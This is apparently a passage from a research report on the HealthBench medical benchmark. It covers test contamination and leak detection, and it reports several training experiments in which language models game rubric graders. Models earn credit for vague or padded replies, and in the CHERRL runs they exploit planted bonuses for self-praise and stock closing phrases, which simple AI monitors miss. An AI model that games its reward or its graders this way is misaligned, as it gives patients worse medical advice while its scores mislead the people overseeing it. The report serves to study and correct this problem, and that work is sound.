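A stricter split would keep a whole behaviour out of training, for example by removing every criterion about asking for missing information, and then test whether the model still improved at it. Optum's researchers went further by using a test written by other people, CSEDB, a Chinese test of safety and effectiveness with its own criteria. The model trained with the Health-SCORE reward scored higher on it than those trained with the other rewards they tried. This is good evidence that some of what the model learned was not specific to HealthBench's physicians. But CSEDB also marks replies against lists of criteria, so a general habit of satisfying rubrics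 would help on both tests.

### How HealthBench could enter training by accident

A developer could train on HealthBench unintentionally, because the test can leak into training data in several ways, the simplest being copying between datasets. *MedPsy* used only the public training portions of other medical datasets, but an audit found training questions from one exam dataset, MedQA, in the test portion of another, MedXpertQA, and a similar overlap between two further datasets. HealthBench conversations could be copied into other datasets in the same way, and a later user might not recognise them if someone had removed the HealthBench name.

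Synthetic rubrics are another possible source of HealthBench text in training data. When a language model is prompted with HealthBench examples to write new criteria, as in *InfiMed-ORBIT*, it can reuse some of their wording. If someone publishes those rubrics as a new dataset, a developer may train on them without knowing of their link to HealthBench.

Research papers also print HealthBench conversations alongside model replies, criteria and verdicts. A web scrape of such a page collects the question, a good reply and an explanation of why the reply earned points. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that such discussions, paraphrases and synthetic data can remain in training data after a developer removes every exact copy of a test question.

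A model can learn to write the kind of answers HealthBench rewards by imitating another model. *InfiMed-ORBIT* trained Qwen3-4B to imitate 2,000 of Baichuan-M2's replies to questions from outside HealthBench. Without any rubric reward, Qwen3-4B's score on 200 conversations from HealthBench Hard rose by 6.3 points. The training used no test conversations or criteria, so this isn't contamination, and some of the gain may reflect better medical advice. But if M2 writes long, thorough answers because rubrics rewarded them, models trained to imitate it will tend to write them too.

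### Filters and detection

The usual safeguard is to search the training data for test questions and delete any matches. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open models, reports a search for eight-token sequences shared with 208 benchmarks. Matches appeared in at most 0.026% of documents in any part of the data. The developers acknowledge that this method misses paraphrases and translations.

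*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), on two Nvidia models, describes a more thorough filter. It looks for shared runs of words and similar meanings, then Claude Opus 4.6 judges the likely matches. This should catch many paraphrases. However, the filter compares only the user's side of each training example with the benchmark questions. HealthBench's criteria are at least as valuable as its questions, and the filter could miss a file that contains the criteria without the conversations.

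Outsiders usually can't search a company's training data, so they have to look for signs of leaked test questions in the model itself. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave open base models a few solved problems from a test and let them keep writing. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out other problems from the same test with their official solutions, and in one case reproduced a typo. It did this for 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test. When the paper counted every leaked item as wrong, ERNIE fell from first to last among four models. The paper's 20 benchmarks did not include HealthBench.

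This method suits tests with one official answer, because it counts a leak only if the model reproduces both the question and that answer exactly. HealthBench accepts many different replies, so a model could have trained on a conversation and still answer it in new words. Another common sign of a leak is that the model assigns high probability to the text of a test question, but this is also weak evidence, since many people ask about back pain or fevers in similar words.

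Training on HealthBench is even harder to detect when the developer uses reinforcement learning. The model is trained to write replies, not to reproduce users' questions, and in most set-ups its input never includes the criteria. A developer could train on all 5,000 conversations with a rubric reward and end up with a model that has an inflated HealthBench score but recites none of the conversations, so a recitation test would not detect the training.

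Asking a model to list the criteria for a conversation might work better if it has seen them. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports a similar experiment with programming agents. For a task about harmonising a melody, Kimi K3.1 Pro listed four vocal ranges that appeared only in the hidden tests. It produced apparent hidden rules on 34 of 66 tasks, compared with 6 for its predecessor. On HealthBench, the investigator would have to ignore common criteria, because any good model could guess that a physician wants to know about other medicines. An unusual detail that the question doesn't suggest would be much stronger evidence that the model had seen the criteria.

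Investigators could also change details in the conversations. This test doesn't depend on the model having memorised any text. For example, if the user with black stools had already said they don't take blood thinners, a model that still asked about blood thinners might be repeating a question that had earned points before. It might also have missed that detail, so investigators would need to make many such changes and compare the model with others. The most convincing check would be a new set of conversations from similar physicians, but producing one would be slow. According to *Health-SCORE*, the original physicians' work took 11 months.

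There appears to be no published evidence that GPT-5, Claude, Gemini or any other named commercial model trained on HealthBench's test conversations or their criteria. This is weak reassurance because nobody seems to have published a test of those models that could have detected such training. The contamination check in *InfiMed-ORBIT* compared two parts of HealthBench and didn't look for traces of it in any commercial model.

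## Scale AI's experiment on grader errors and gaps in the rubric

A model can learn to raise its HealthBench score without giving better answers, even if it has never seen a HealthBench conversation. The most detailed evidence comes from Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI, a US company that supplies training data for AI models. They trained a small model on medical rubrics, then measured how much of its apparent progress came from a lenient grader and how much from gaps in the rubrics.

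### Two training runs and a panel

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 12,519 medical questions from RubricHub, a public collection of questions with criteria written by language models. According to *RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), several models first draft criteria with a sample answer for reference, and another step merges the drafts. A final stage adds stricter criteria based on what makes two very good answers exceptional. Medical questions have more than 30 criteria on average. Li and colleagues used the collection to train Qwen3-14B to a HealthBench score of 69.3, above GPT-5's 67.2 at launch.

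The rubrics can be odd, though. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) prints one for a question about the age at which children typically get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation common in toddlers. Some of the 16 criteria cover the age range. Others require a section titled "Upper Age Limit", a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors, and two technical names for the injury, each used at least twice. Two criteria call for a brief answer that stays on the age range, but a reply that meets all the others can hardly do that.

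The two medical training runs differed only in the grader that supplied the rewards. One used GPT-4o-mini, a cheap and fairly weak grader, and the other used gpt-oss-120b. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6), which were not used in training, checked the results. On the untrained model's replies, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of criteria and gpt-oss-120b on 92.1%. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated both runs on science questions and found similar patterns.

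### Credit that the panel rejects

To track grader errors, Mahmoud and colleagues tested the model on 300 held-out questions every 25 training steps, where a step is one update of the model's weights. They looked only at newly credited criteria, meaning those that the training grader marked as met at this check but not at the previous one:

exploitation rate = (weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject) ÷ (weight of all newly credited criteria)

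Suppose the grader credits a reply to the ibuprofen question for telling the user to stop the drug (7 points) and for asking about blood thinners (5 points). The panel agrees on the first item, but all three models reject the second because the reply mentions blood thinners without asking about them. The exploitation rate is then 5 ÷ 12, or 42%. This measure is conservative, since the rate would have been zero if even one panel model had credited the second item.

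The exploitation rate rose from 39% at the first check to 65% with the weak grader, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong grader. Larger versions of the model, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, also started near 39% under the weak grader and rose by about 25 points.

The rise could have happened without the model getting better at fooling its grader. A model's replies vary between attempts, so some criteria count as newly credited when the model has learned nothing. Once real learning slows, errors will make up more of the new credit even if they are no more common than before. The strong grader's 15% to 21% is also uncertain. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the graders with medical experts on about 3,200 verdicts. gpt-oss-120b matched the experts about as well as the panel models did (80.2 on a 100-point agreement scale, against 79.7 to 80.9), so the panel may be wrong where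 the two disagree.

HealthBench scores provide a check that doesn't depend on the panel. Mahmoud and colleagues tested both runs on the same 1,000 HealthBench conversations, with GPT-4.1 as the grader. On the 0–100 scale, the scores were:

| Training step | Weak grader | Strong grader |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 21.4 | 21.4 |
| 100 | 25.5 | 26.6 |
| 200 | 29.3 | 30.3 |
| 350 | 28.5 | 31.9 |
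| 450 | 27.7 | 31.6 |

The weak-grader run peaked at step 200 and then lost about a fifth of its gain. Mahmoud and colleagues say a quarter, but their figures give 19%. The drop is only 1.5 points, and the standard error on 1,000 conversations is about one point, so the drop is weak evidence on its own. The final gap of 3.9 points between the two runs is more convincing. Still, the model trained with the weak grader finished 6.3 points above the base model, more than half the gain from training with the strong grader.

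Yang and colleagues found a similar split with a newer model, Qwen3-8B, also trained on RubricHub with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. On HealthBench Hard, GPT-4o-mini's scores climbed to 72 during training, while scores from a stronger grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, peaked at 31.2 around step 240 and then fell. A constant excess in GPT-4o-mini's scores could explain the gap between the two graders, but not why their scores moved in opposite directions.

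### Three kinds of grader error

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which a training grader credited a criterion that the whole panel rejected. They used one language model to describe each error and another to sort the descriptions. Nearly all the errors fell into three groups of similar size. In the table, the criteria come from the nursemaid's elbow rubric and the replies are invented.

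| Error | Share | Criterion | Reply that wrongly earns credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a criterion as the whole | 36.0% | Says that the injury is much less common after age 5 and very rare after 7 | "It is much less common after age 5." |
| Treating something implied as stated | 34.6% | States explicitly that the injury is most common between ages 1 and 4 | "It mostly affects toddlers." |
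| Accepting something related but different | 29.4% | Says that the injury peaks between ages 2 and 3 | "It can happen from about 6 months to 6 years." |

Some of these errors are harmless. A parent who reads "toddlers" has learned most of what they wanted to know. But if the grader were equally lenient on a question about drug doses, it would reward a model for mentioning that a maximum dose exists without saying what it is.

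GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many errors as gpt-oss-120b, but the proportions of each kind of error were almost the same. A better grader seems to make the same kinds of mistakes less often.

Checking every training run with three expensive models is impractical, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a warning sign in the model itself. They had the model write replies with the rubric in its instructions, then compared how likely it was to write those replies with and without the rubric. As the model learns what rubrics reward, the two probabilities should move closer together. Under the weak grader, they stopped converging midway through training, within 100 steps of the point where the panel's scores peaked. The training grader's own scores did not provide this warning, because they kept rising almost to the end.

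In this test, the untrained model scored 75 out of 100 with the panel when its instructions included the rubric, while the weak-grader run never got above 38 without it. Like GPT-5 when Optum's researchers gave it their criteria, the base model could do much better just by being told what to include.

### A flaw planted on purpose

Real graders have many weaknesses at once, which makes it hard to say what any one of them does to a model. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by planting a known flaw. Their system, CHERRL, trained Qwen3-4B on HealthBench with an ordinary rubric reward plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever a reply had a certain irrelevant feature. The bonus was worth half as much as a perfect rubric score. They measured the step at which the model began to exploit each bonus,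 and the HealthBench score after training:

| Training reward | Exploitation began | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | | 42.8 |
| Rubric only | | 47.4 |
| Rubric plus bonus for a stock closing phrase, such as "feel free to ask" | step 91 | 44.4 |
| Rubric plus bonus for a warm, reassuring ending | step 68 | 43.2 |
| Rubric plus bonus for praising its own answer | step 460 | 36.1 |

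Ordinary rubric training raised the score by 4.6 points, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it by 6.7. The model never learned to exploit a fourth bonus, which rewarded a particular layout.

The timing depended on how common each feature already was in good replies compared with bad ones. Early in training, warm endings were about as common in both, so the rubric reward did not discourage them. Self-praise was more common in bad replies, so the rubric reward discouraged it for hundreds of steps before the model started earning the bonus. A developer who inspected this run at step 400 would therefore have had little reason to worry.

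The change was also hard to detect from the replies. Two simple AI monitors that examined sampled replies from one training step at a time missed the exploitation in all three HealthBench runs, perhaps because a health answer that ends with "feel free to ask" looks normal. An AI agent that could compare early and late replies did much better and placed the start of the self-praise at step 454.

CHERRL shows that a flaw in the grader can cause a model to get worse, which Mahmoud and colleagues could only infer. But a bonus this large is a more blatant flaw than most real graders have. Wang and colleagues also don't describe keeping any HealthBench conversations out of training, so the 47.4 may partly reflect training on the test conversations. The comparison between their runs is still fair, since any such training was the same for all of them.

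### Whether a more accurate grader always helps

However, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) found in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* that the most accurate graders didn't reliably produce the best models. They trained Qwen3 models on 3,600 HealthBench conversations with a range of graders, then had three frontier models score the results on other HealthBench conversations. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 46 when trained with Grok 4.20 as the grader and only 37 with gpt-oss-20b, although gpt-oss-20b agreed more closely with the frontier models. With Gemma 4 26B, an inexpensive open model, it scored 45.

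One reason may be that the training algorithm compares replies to the same question. A grader that is equally lenient towards all of them does little damage, but one that consistently favours a particular style can do a lot, even if it makes fewer mistakes. Overall accuracy doesn't distinguish between these cases. Very low accuracy can still do harm, since the least accurate grader that Plesner and colleagues used for training left their smallest model well below its starting score.

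Grading 1,000 HealthBench replies cost about $133 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 45 cents with Gemma 4 26B, though the two graded under different settings. A training run needs at least tens of thousands of graded replies, so developers will keep using cheap graders. The results of Plesner and colleagues suggest that some of these are good enough, but the team scored the trained models with the same kind of rubric used in training, so the experiment couldn't detect gaps in the rubrics.

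### Higher scores and worse answers

Mahmoud and colleagues checked for this problem in the run with the strong grader by having the panel of three models compare the trained model's replies to 500 test questions with the base model's. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the base model on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without seeing a rubric.

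The rubric-free judges also rated each reply from 1 to 7 on several qualities. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the comparison on HealthBench conversations, which the model had not trained on:

| Quality | RubricHub, base | RubricHub, trained | HealthBench, base | HealthBench, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | 4.60 | 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | 4.78 | 4.36 |
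| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | 5.42 | 4.04 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | 5.82 | 5.56 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | 5.11 | 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | 4.64 | 4.41 |

On RubricHub questions, completeness rose by 1.07 points and every other score fell, conciseness the most. The average reply grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Overall quality fell in both runs, but more than twice as far with the weak grader as with the better one.

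The HealthBench columns are less dramatic but matter more for interpreting developers' reports. Excluding ties, judges with the rubric preferred the trained model on 68% of HealthBench conversations, while judges without it preferred the base model on 57%. The HealthBench score rose from 21.2 to 30.8, a gain a company would want to announce, but the judges' ratings of overall quality fell by about a quarter of a point. The trained model's replies were 1,377 characters longer on average, and OpenAI's length correction would remove 8.2 of the 9.6 points gained.

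HealthBench scores therefore revealed the grader errors but not the gaps in the rubric. In the run with the weak grader, the score fell late in training because GPT-4.1 didn't make all of the same errors as GPT-4o-mini. In the run with the strong grader, the score rose while the judged quality of the answers declined, because HealthBench's rubrics have some of the same gaps as RubricHub's. This makes the 69.3 that Li and colleagues reported for their RubricHub model hard to interpret. They used a different base model and discouraged very long replies, so their model may have avoided the problem, but its HealthBench score isn't enough to tell.

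### Points for including and points for avoiding

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that quality declined because the rubrics give more weight to including something than to being correct or avoiding something. The imbalance is larger in RubricHub, where inclusion accounts for 90.2% of the weight and avoidance for 8.6%, than in HealthBench (76.1% and 22.5%), which may be why quality declined less on HealthBench. Criteria for advice such as seeing a doctor make up 18.6% of HealthBench's weight, compared with 7.8% for criteria about whether the reply is correct.

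Some imbalance is hard to avoid because nobody can list every false or irrelevant thing a model might add. Li and colleagues, who built RubricHub, deliberately made the imbalance worse by dropping criteria with negative points, because the model trained with them scored 63.2 on HealthBench, compared with 66.2 without them. They attribute the lower score to graders' poor accuracy on negative criteria, a problem Baichuan's researchers also ran into. But Li and colleagues were also choosing a reward by its effect on HealthBench, which mostly rewards inclusion and so will tend to favour rewards that do the same.

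The trained model's behaviour fits this explanation. On RubricHub questions, the share of inclusion criteria it met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The biggest improvement was in safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%, although the rubric-free judges rated the trained model's replies slightly less safe. On HealthBench, the share of inclusion criteria it met rose from 40.6% to 49.3%, and the share of avoidance criteria hardly changed.

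The trained model also made more false claims, mainly because it made more claims overall. Mahmoud and colleagues compared replies to the same question at different points in training. Replies that met more inclusion criteria were longer and contained more false statements, but the proportion of false claims was no higher.

Mahmoud and colleagues call this evidence correlational because they never changed the balance of the criteria and measured the effect. Their categories can also reasonably be questioned, since a criterion such as "says that the injury peaks between ages 2 and 3" counts as inclusion, but a reply earns the points only by getting the ages right. Much of the 76.1% therefore rewards accuracy too, and replies escape penalty mainly for false or useless material that no criterion mentions.

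Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, came closer to testing the cause. They used the same base model, medical questions and instructions for the rubric-free judge. A model trained on coverage alone again lost to its base model, winning 10.6% of comparisons on RubricHub questions and 22.1% on HealthBench. They then changed the reward so that the sentences in a reply also had to be true and help meet some criterion. The new model covered about as much of the rubrics in replies less than half as long, and it won 68.0% and 74.1% of comparisons, respectively.

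This is good evidence that the missing penalty for false and needless content caused much of the damage. It also suggests that rubrics can still be useful in training if something else checks the rest of the answer. But the new reward is based on almost the same qualities as the judge's instructions, so some of the improvement may come from training the model to score well with the judge that later assessed it. Ryu and colleagues report that their model also beat the base model when they worded the judge's instructions differently.

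### Judges, doctors and larger models

Mahmoud and colleagues told the rubric-free judges to score a long list with several errors lower than a shorter, fully accurate answer. On the scale for factual correctness, a reply with one or two false claims gets a 5 and a reply with five or more gets a 1, whatever its length. These priorities are sensible for medicine, but they favor shorter answers, and a judge whose instructions stressed thoroughness might have preferred the trained model more often. All three judges did prefer the base model, each on 68% to 73% of RubricHub questions.

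No doctor or patient compared the two models' answers. The medical experts in the study checked verdicts on single criteria, for replies by older GPT-4 models to different questions. Those checks support using the panel as a grader, but they are little evidence of whether doctors would share its overall preferences. A doctor might forgive a long answer if it contains the one warning a patient needs, or might be even harsher than the panel about a wrong dose.

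Training is partly random, and Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setting only once, so a repeat could produce a somewhat different peak or a smaller decline. Yang and colleagues and Ryu and colleagues found similar results, so the whole pattern is unlikely to be an accident. However, Yang and colleagues tested only for grader errors, and all three teams trained on RubricHub.

The models are also small. Mahmoud and colleagues tested the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models only with the weak grader and report no rubric-free comparison for either. A 7-billion-parameter model has limited medical knowledge, so when a rubric reward pushes it to say more, much of what it adds may be wrong. A frontier model knows more and could add true and useful details. But size alone doesn't solve the problem, because Baichuan saw false claims increase under a rubric reward in a 235-billion-parameter model.

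## Two experiments on how criteria are added up into a reward

In the Scale AI experiment, Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model that earned higher rubric scores with answers that judges liked less, and they suspected that the rubrics contained too few penalties. In two papers from the autumn of 2026, researchers instead examined the arithmetic that turns a list of verdicts into a single reward. Both teams changed the arithmetic, trained the model again and checked whether its answers still got worse.

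### Coverage up, appropriateness down

The first paper, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), starts with an ordinary training run of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on RubricHub's medical questions. The run uses a summed reward, which adds up the points of the criteria that a reply meets. The paper does this run three times, with different random seeds, and reports two scores. Coverage is the usual score on the full HealthBench test. Appropriateness, as the paper calls it, is the score on the HealthBench Consensus criteria, which measure whether a reply gets the main decision right for the user. The training used neither set of criteria.

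Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The average reply grew from about 3,000 characters to 11,700.

In one Consensus conversation, the user writes only "My baby has a fever." Two criteria apply. The first requires the reply to recommend care with enough urgency, without alarming the parent or burying the referral in text. The second requires it to either ask for the facts that decide whether this is an emergency or explain what to do in each likely case. The trained model wrote 10,890 characters, around 1,800 words, and the grader marked both criteria as not met. In its reply to another question, the model correctly advises calling 911, but only after 2,165 characters, and a frightened user may not read that far.

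The direction of the change is better established than its size. These scores come from DeepSeek-V4-Pro. With the stricter GPT-5.6 Luna as grader, appropriateness fell from 33.7 to 14.4, and with Doubao-lite, a relative of the model that supplied the training rewards, it fell only from 78.0 to 69.8. DeepSeek-V4-Pro agrees with physicians almost as well as the average physician does (0.62 against 0.65), but clearly less well on the criteria for complex responses (0.45 against 0.57). Judges who saw no rubric also preferred the base model, in 66% of decided comparisons for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 94% for GPT-5.6 Luna. (Frontier models score around 95 on Consensus with OpenAI's grader, so they show no collapse of this kind.)

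### How easy points make up for a missed referral

In a sum, a criterion is worth the same number of points however hard it is to meet. A reply that misses the most important one can therefore make up the loss by meeting several easy ones. The researchers call this compensation. Here is an invented rubric for the baby with a fever, with its criteria sorted into two groups:

| Criterion | Group | Points | Short reply | Long reply |
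|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says that a feverish baby under three months needs a doctor urgently | Urgency | 10 | met | not met |
| Lists warning signs, such as a rash or trouble breathing | Urgency | 6 | met | met |
| Suggests regular feeds | Home care | 4 | not met | met |
| Explains how to take a temperature | Home care | 4 | not met | met |
| Suggests light clothing | Home care | 3 | not met | met |
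| **Summed reward** | | 27 | 16/27 = 0.59 | 17/27 = 0.63 |
| **Grouped reward** | | 27 | 16/27 = 0.59 | 11/27 = 0.41 |

The long reply gets the higher summed reward, even though it never tells the parent of a newborn to see a doctor. A small model can mention light clothing in any reply about fever, but it can't reliably work out who needs urgent care. Both kinds of criteria add to the reward, so the model will tend to learn to meet the easy ones first.

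The researchers checked for this incentive before any training. They edited the base model's answers to 300 clinical questions and measured how the summed reward changed, on a 0–100 scale. Naming a medical item without explaining it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Recommending a needless high-risk test changed it by 0.3. Deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by 0.9, while paraphrasing alone raised it by 1.1. An answer that lost its key recommendation but named an extra medical item could therefore receive a much higher reward than the original.

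### Points for complete groups

The proposed remedy is a grouped reward. A language model sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the steps of a consultation, such as recognising an emergency or planning tests. A group then earns its points only if all of its criteria hold:

reward = (points of the groups in which every criterion holds) ÷ (points of all groups)

A group is worth the sum of its criteria's points, ignoring minus signs, and a penalty criterion counts as met when the reply avoids the fault. In the example, the long reply missed the referral, so it also loses the six points for warning signs in the same group, and the short reply now scores higher.

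Grouping also changes what is worth learning. If criteria hold independently of one another, the gain from going from never meeting a criterion to always meeting it is

gain = (the group's points ÷ all points) × (chance that the rest of the group holds)

Suppose the model gives the urgent referral in 20% of its replies and never lists warning signs. Under the sum, learning to list them every time adds 6/27, or 0.22, to the average reward. With groups it adds 0.2 × 16/27, or 0.12, because the warning signs earn nothing in the 80% of replies without a referral. Once the model always lists them, each additional referral completes the group and earns 16 points, compared with 10 under the sum.

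The full method, ProRubric, also rewrites each group as a short paragraph and adds a failure clause, a condition (such as delaying urgent care) that voids the group whatever else the reply contains. The training grader gives one verdict per paragraph. After training with this reward, the same base model answered "My baby has a fever" in 5,277 characters and met both of the physicians' criteria.

### What the controls rule out

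Several other things could have caused the fall in appropriateness, so the researchers trained more versions of the model, changing one thing at a time. Each row is the average of three runs, apart from the base model:

| Reward in training | Appropriateness | Coverage | Characters per reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Sum, with half the maximum reply length | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
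| Sum, with critical criteria worth more | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Same criteria, grouped word for word | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one overall rating | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |

Grouping the criteria, without rewriting or adding any, raised appropriateness by 8.9 points over the plain sum, recovering about a third of the original loss. The worst of the three grouped runs (31.9) scored higher than the best of the summed runs (28.4). Rewriting the groups and adding failure clauses raised appropriateness by another 1.9 points, which is within the variation between runs.

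Giving the important criteria more weight didn't fix the problem. The researchers tripled the points for criteria tagged as critical, removed duplicates and criteria about formatting, and turned criteria about needless tests into small penalties. In the invented example, tripling the referral's points would put the short reply far ahead. But in real training the model could still collect points for meeting the other criteria, which may be why the change made no difference.

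The evidence on length is less clear than the paper suggests. Halving the maximum length cut the average reply by 42%, to 6,800 characters, without improving appropriateness, but that is still more than twice the base model's average. Other runs included a penalty for drifting from the base model. Weak penalties didn't shorten the summed model's replies, but a strong one cut them to 4,100 characters, with appropriateness at 49.3 and coverage rising only to 28.4. The researchers discount this result because the model had almost stopped learning. The result for ProRubric with a weaker penalty is harder to discount. It reached 48.0 on appropriateness and 30.5 on coverage with 4,900 characters per reply, so it kept nearly half of ProRubric's gain in coverage and lost only 6 points of appropriateness.

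A much simpler method, giving one rating for the whole checklist, did as well as ProRubric. The best version that Gunjal and colleagues tried also used a single rating. With the larger Qwen3-8B, the single rating scored 47.6 on appropriateness, compared with 45.8 for ProRubric and 29.5 for the sum.

The researchers also tried fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers and receives no reward. Appropriateness rose to 66.3, well above the base model, and coverage was level with ProRubric's. The examples came from RubricHub, whose creators had kept the answer with the best rubric score out of six for each question. Rubrics can evidently help to select good answers, even when training on a summed rubric reward produces bad ones. But imitation differs from reinforcement learning in many other ways, so this result doesn't show that summing the criteria caused the bad answers. The fine-tuned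 model also lost 5.7 points on MedQA, a multiple-choice medical exam, while ProRubric lost 0.1.

ProRubric still scored well below the base model on appropriateness, at 36.8 against 54.1, and at 45.8 against 62.5 with Qwen3-8B. Judge models given no rubric disagreed about which answers were better. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred ProRubric's in about two thirds of decided comparisons, while GPT-5.6 Luna preferred the base model's in 80%. Changing how criteria are added up therefore reduced the damage from training, but these results don't show that training improved the answers overall.

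### A reward for needed and correct sentences

Ryu and colleagues start from a different complaint, that a coverage reward counts what a reply contains and ignores the rest. Their reward, FORK, uses two quantities:

coverage C = (points of the criteria met) ÷ (points of all criteria)

precision P = (sentences that are both needed and correct) ÷ (all sentences)

reward = (1 + β²) × P × C ÷ (β² × P + C)

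Higher values of β give coverage more weight. At β = 1 the reward is 2PC ÷ (P + C), the harmonic mean, which stays low if either quantity is low. Suppose a reply covers 80% of the rubric in 40 sentences, of which only 10 are needed and correct. Its reward is 0.38, and even perfect coverage would raise it only to 0.40. A reply that covers 60% of the rubric in 10 sentences, 8 of them needed and correct, earns 0.69.

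A grader decides which sentences are needed by linking each criterion the reply meets to the sentences that help meet it. Those sentences split one unit of credit equally, so if four sentences tell the user to see a doctor, each gets a quarter. The grader then sets a minimum credit for that reply, and sentences below it count as unneeded. Separately, the grader marks a sentence as incorrect if any claim in it is wrong.

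Ryu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on RubricHub's medical questions with FORK and with several alternatives. GPT-5.4 then scored the models' HealthBench replies for coverage and compared them with the base model's without seeing a rubric:

| Reward in training | HealthBench coverage | Preferred to the base model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 13.4 | |
| Standard coverage reward | 25.9 | 7.1 |
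| More weight on criteria about what to avoid | 25.7 | 6.3 |
| Two general criteria added (needed, correct) | 26.1 | 18.5 |
| New criteria at every training step | 25.7 | 22.1 |
| Grader's overall preference | 22.8 | 71.6 |
| FORK | 25.2 | 74.1 |

The previous section gave a figure of 22.1% for a model trained on coverage alone. That figure and the 10.6% for RubricHub questions both come from the version with new criteria at every step. The standard reward did worse, at 7.1% and 3.1% respectively.

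The standard reward and FORK differ by only 0.7 points in coverage, so the usual kind of score hardly distinguishes a model that the judge almost always rejected from one that it usually preferred. The standard model was an unusually weak opponent, though. In one example, a user asks whether allergies cause coughing. The model answers, signs off with "Stay well! Qwen", and then answers the question again several times. Its replies to RubricHub questions averaged 9,195 characters, compared with 3,533 for FORK. That is about as much as the 2,000-token training limit allows, so many of the standard model's replies probably ran until they hit the limit.

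FORK's advantage over the base model is smaller than a reader might infer from the 74.1% figure. The judge's rating of overall quality rose from 4.94 to 5.20 on a scale from 1 to 7. Completeness and safety improved, but factual correctness fell slightly, from 4.90 to 4.81. The standard reward lowered factual correctness to 3.77, a loss that the precision term apparently mostly prevented.

### Missing penalties or bad arithmetic

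If rubrics contain too few penalties, adding some should help. In the FORK experiments, increasing the weight of existing penalties did nothing useful. This is a weak test of the idea, because extra weight can't penalise a fault that no criterion mentions. Adding two general criteria worked better, raising the preference rate from 7.1% to 18.5%. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, adding a single criterion that required the reply to answer the question asked, stay in scope and suit the user raised the summed model's appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2, almost as much as grouping did.

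The extra criterion also raised ProRubric's appropriateness, from 36.8 to 43.1. Missing criteria and bad arithmetic therefore both seem to lower appropriateness, and fixing one doesn't remove the benefit of fixing the other. The researchers don't count the extra criterion as part of ProRubric because it covers nearly the same thing as the Consensus criteria, so part of the gain may come from training on what the test measures.

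In a comparison by Ryu and colleagues, the results depended heavily on how two requirements, "needed" and "correct", entered the reward. When they were two more items on a long checklist, the preference rate was 18.5%. When the grader applied them to every sentence and the reward combined the result with coverage, the rate was 63.4%, even without FORK's system of credits. The second version both checks replies more closely and gives the two requirements far more influence, so we can't say which change mattered more.

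The two diagnoses conflict over whether summing is itself the problem. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the problem to summing, but Ryu and colleagues also tried a plain average of precision and coverage, which is a sum too. On RubricHub questions, precision was slightly higher than with FORK (55.3 against 53.2) and coverage was lower (26.2 against 32.5). The model was still compensating, but now it offset low coverage with higher precision. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also reports a counterexample to its own diagnosis, a summed reward that raised appropriateness on writing tasks by 16 points over the base model. Summing probably does the most harm when nearly all the terms reward adding content and none has enough weight to discourage it, which is close to what Mahmoud and colleagues suspected.

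The two rewards would also score some replies differently. Suppose both replies to the baby's parent contain only needed and correct sentences, so that precision is 1. FORK gives 0.74 to the short reply and 0.77 to the long one that leaves out the urgent referral, while the grouped reward scores the short one much higher. If a reply completes every group and then adds two pages of harmless but useless advice, FORK penalises the extra advice, but the grouped reward doesn't unless a failure clause covers it.

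In both papers, a grader that judged the reply as a whole did about as well as the paper's more elaborate method. A single overall rating matched ProRubric, and a reward based on the grader's overall preference came within 2.5 points of FORK's preference rate, though with lower coverage. Separate criteria make a reward easier to inspect, but training seems to go better when the reward also reflects how the parts fit together.

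### Whether a model could game the new rewards

ProRubric stops a reply from making up for a missed criterion with others in the same group, but not with points from other groups. One of its rubrics is for a user with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. Recognising the emergency is worth 59 points, discussing possible causes 118, describing the expected tests 36 and communicating clearly 20. A reply that never sends the user to hospital can still earn 174 of the 233 points, or 0.75. A reply that earns only the emergency points scores 0.25. Those points also require advice about not eating or drinking before a possible operation, so a reply that said only "Go to the emergency department now" would earn nothing.

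Longer answers also still get higher rewards. In a small test on 35 medical answers, adding correct material that nobody had asked for raised the summed reward by 41.4 points and ProRubric's by 48.8. This is consistent with ProRubric's replies remaining more than three times as long as the base model's.

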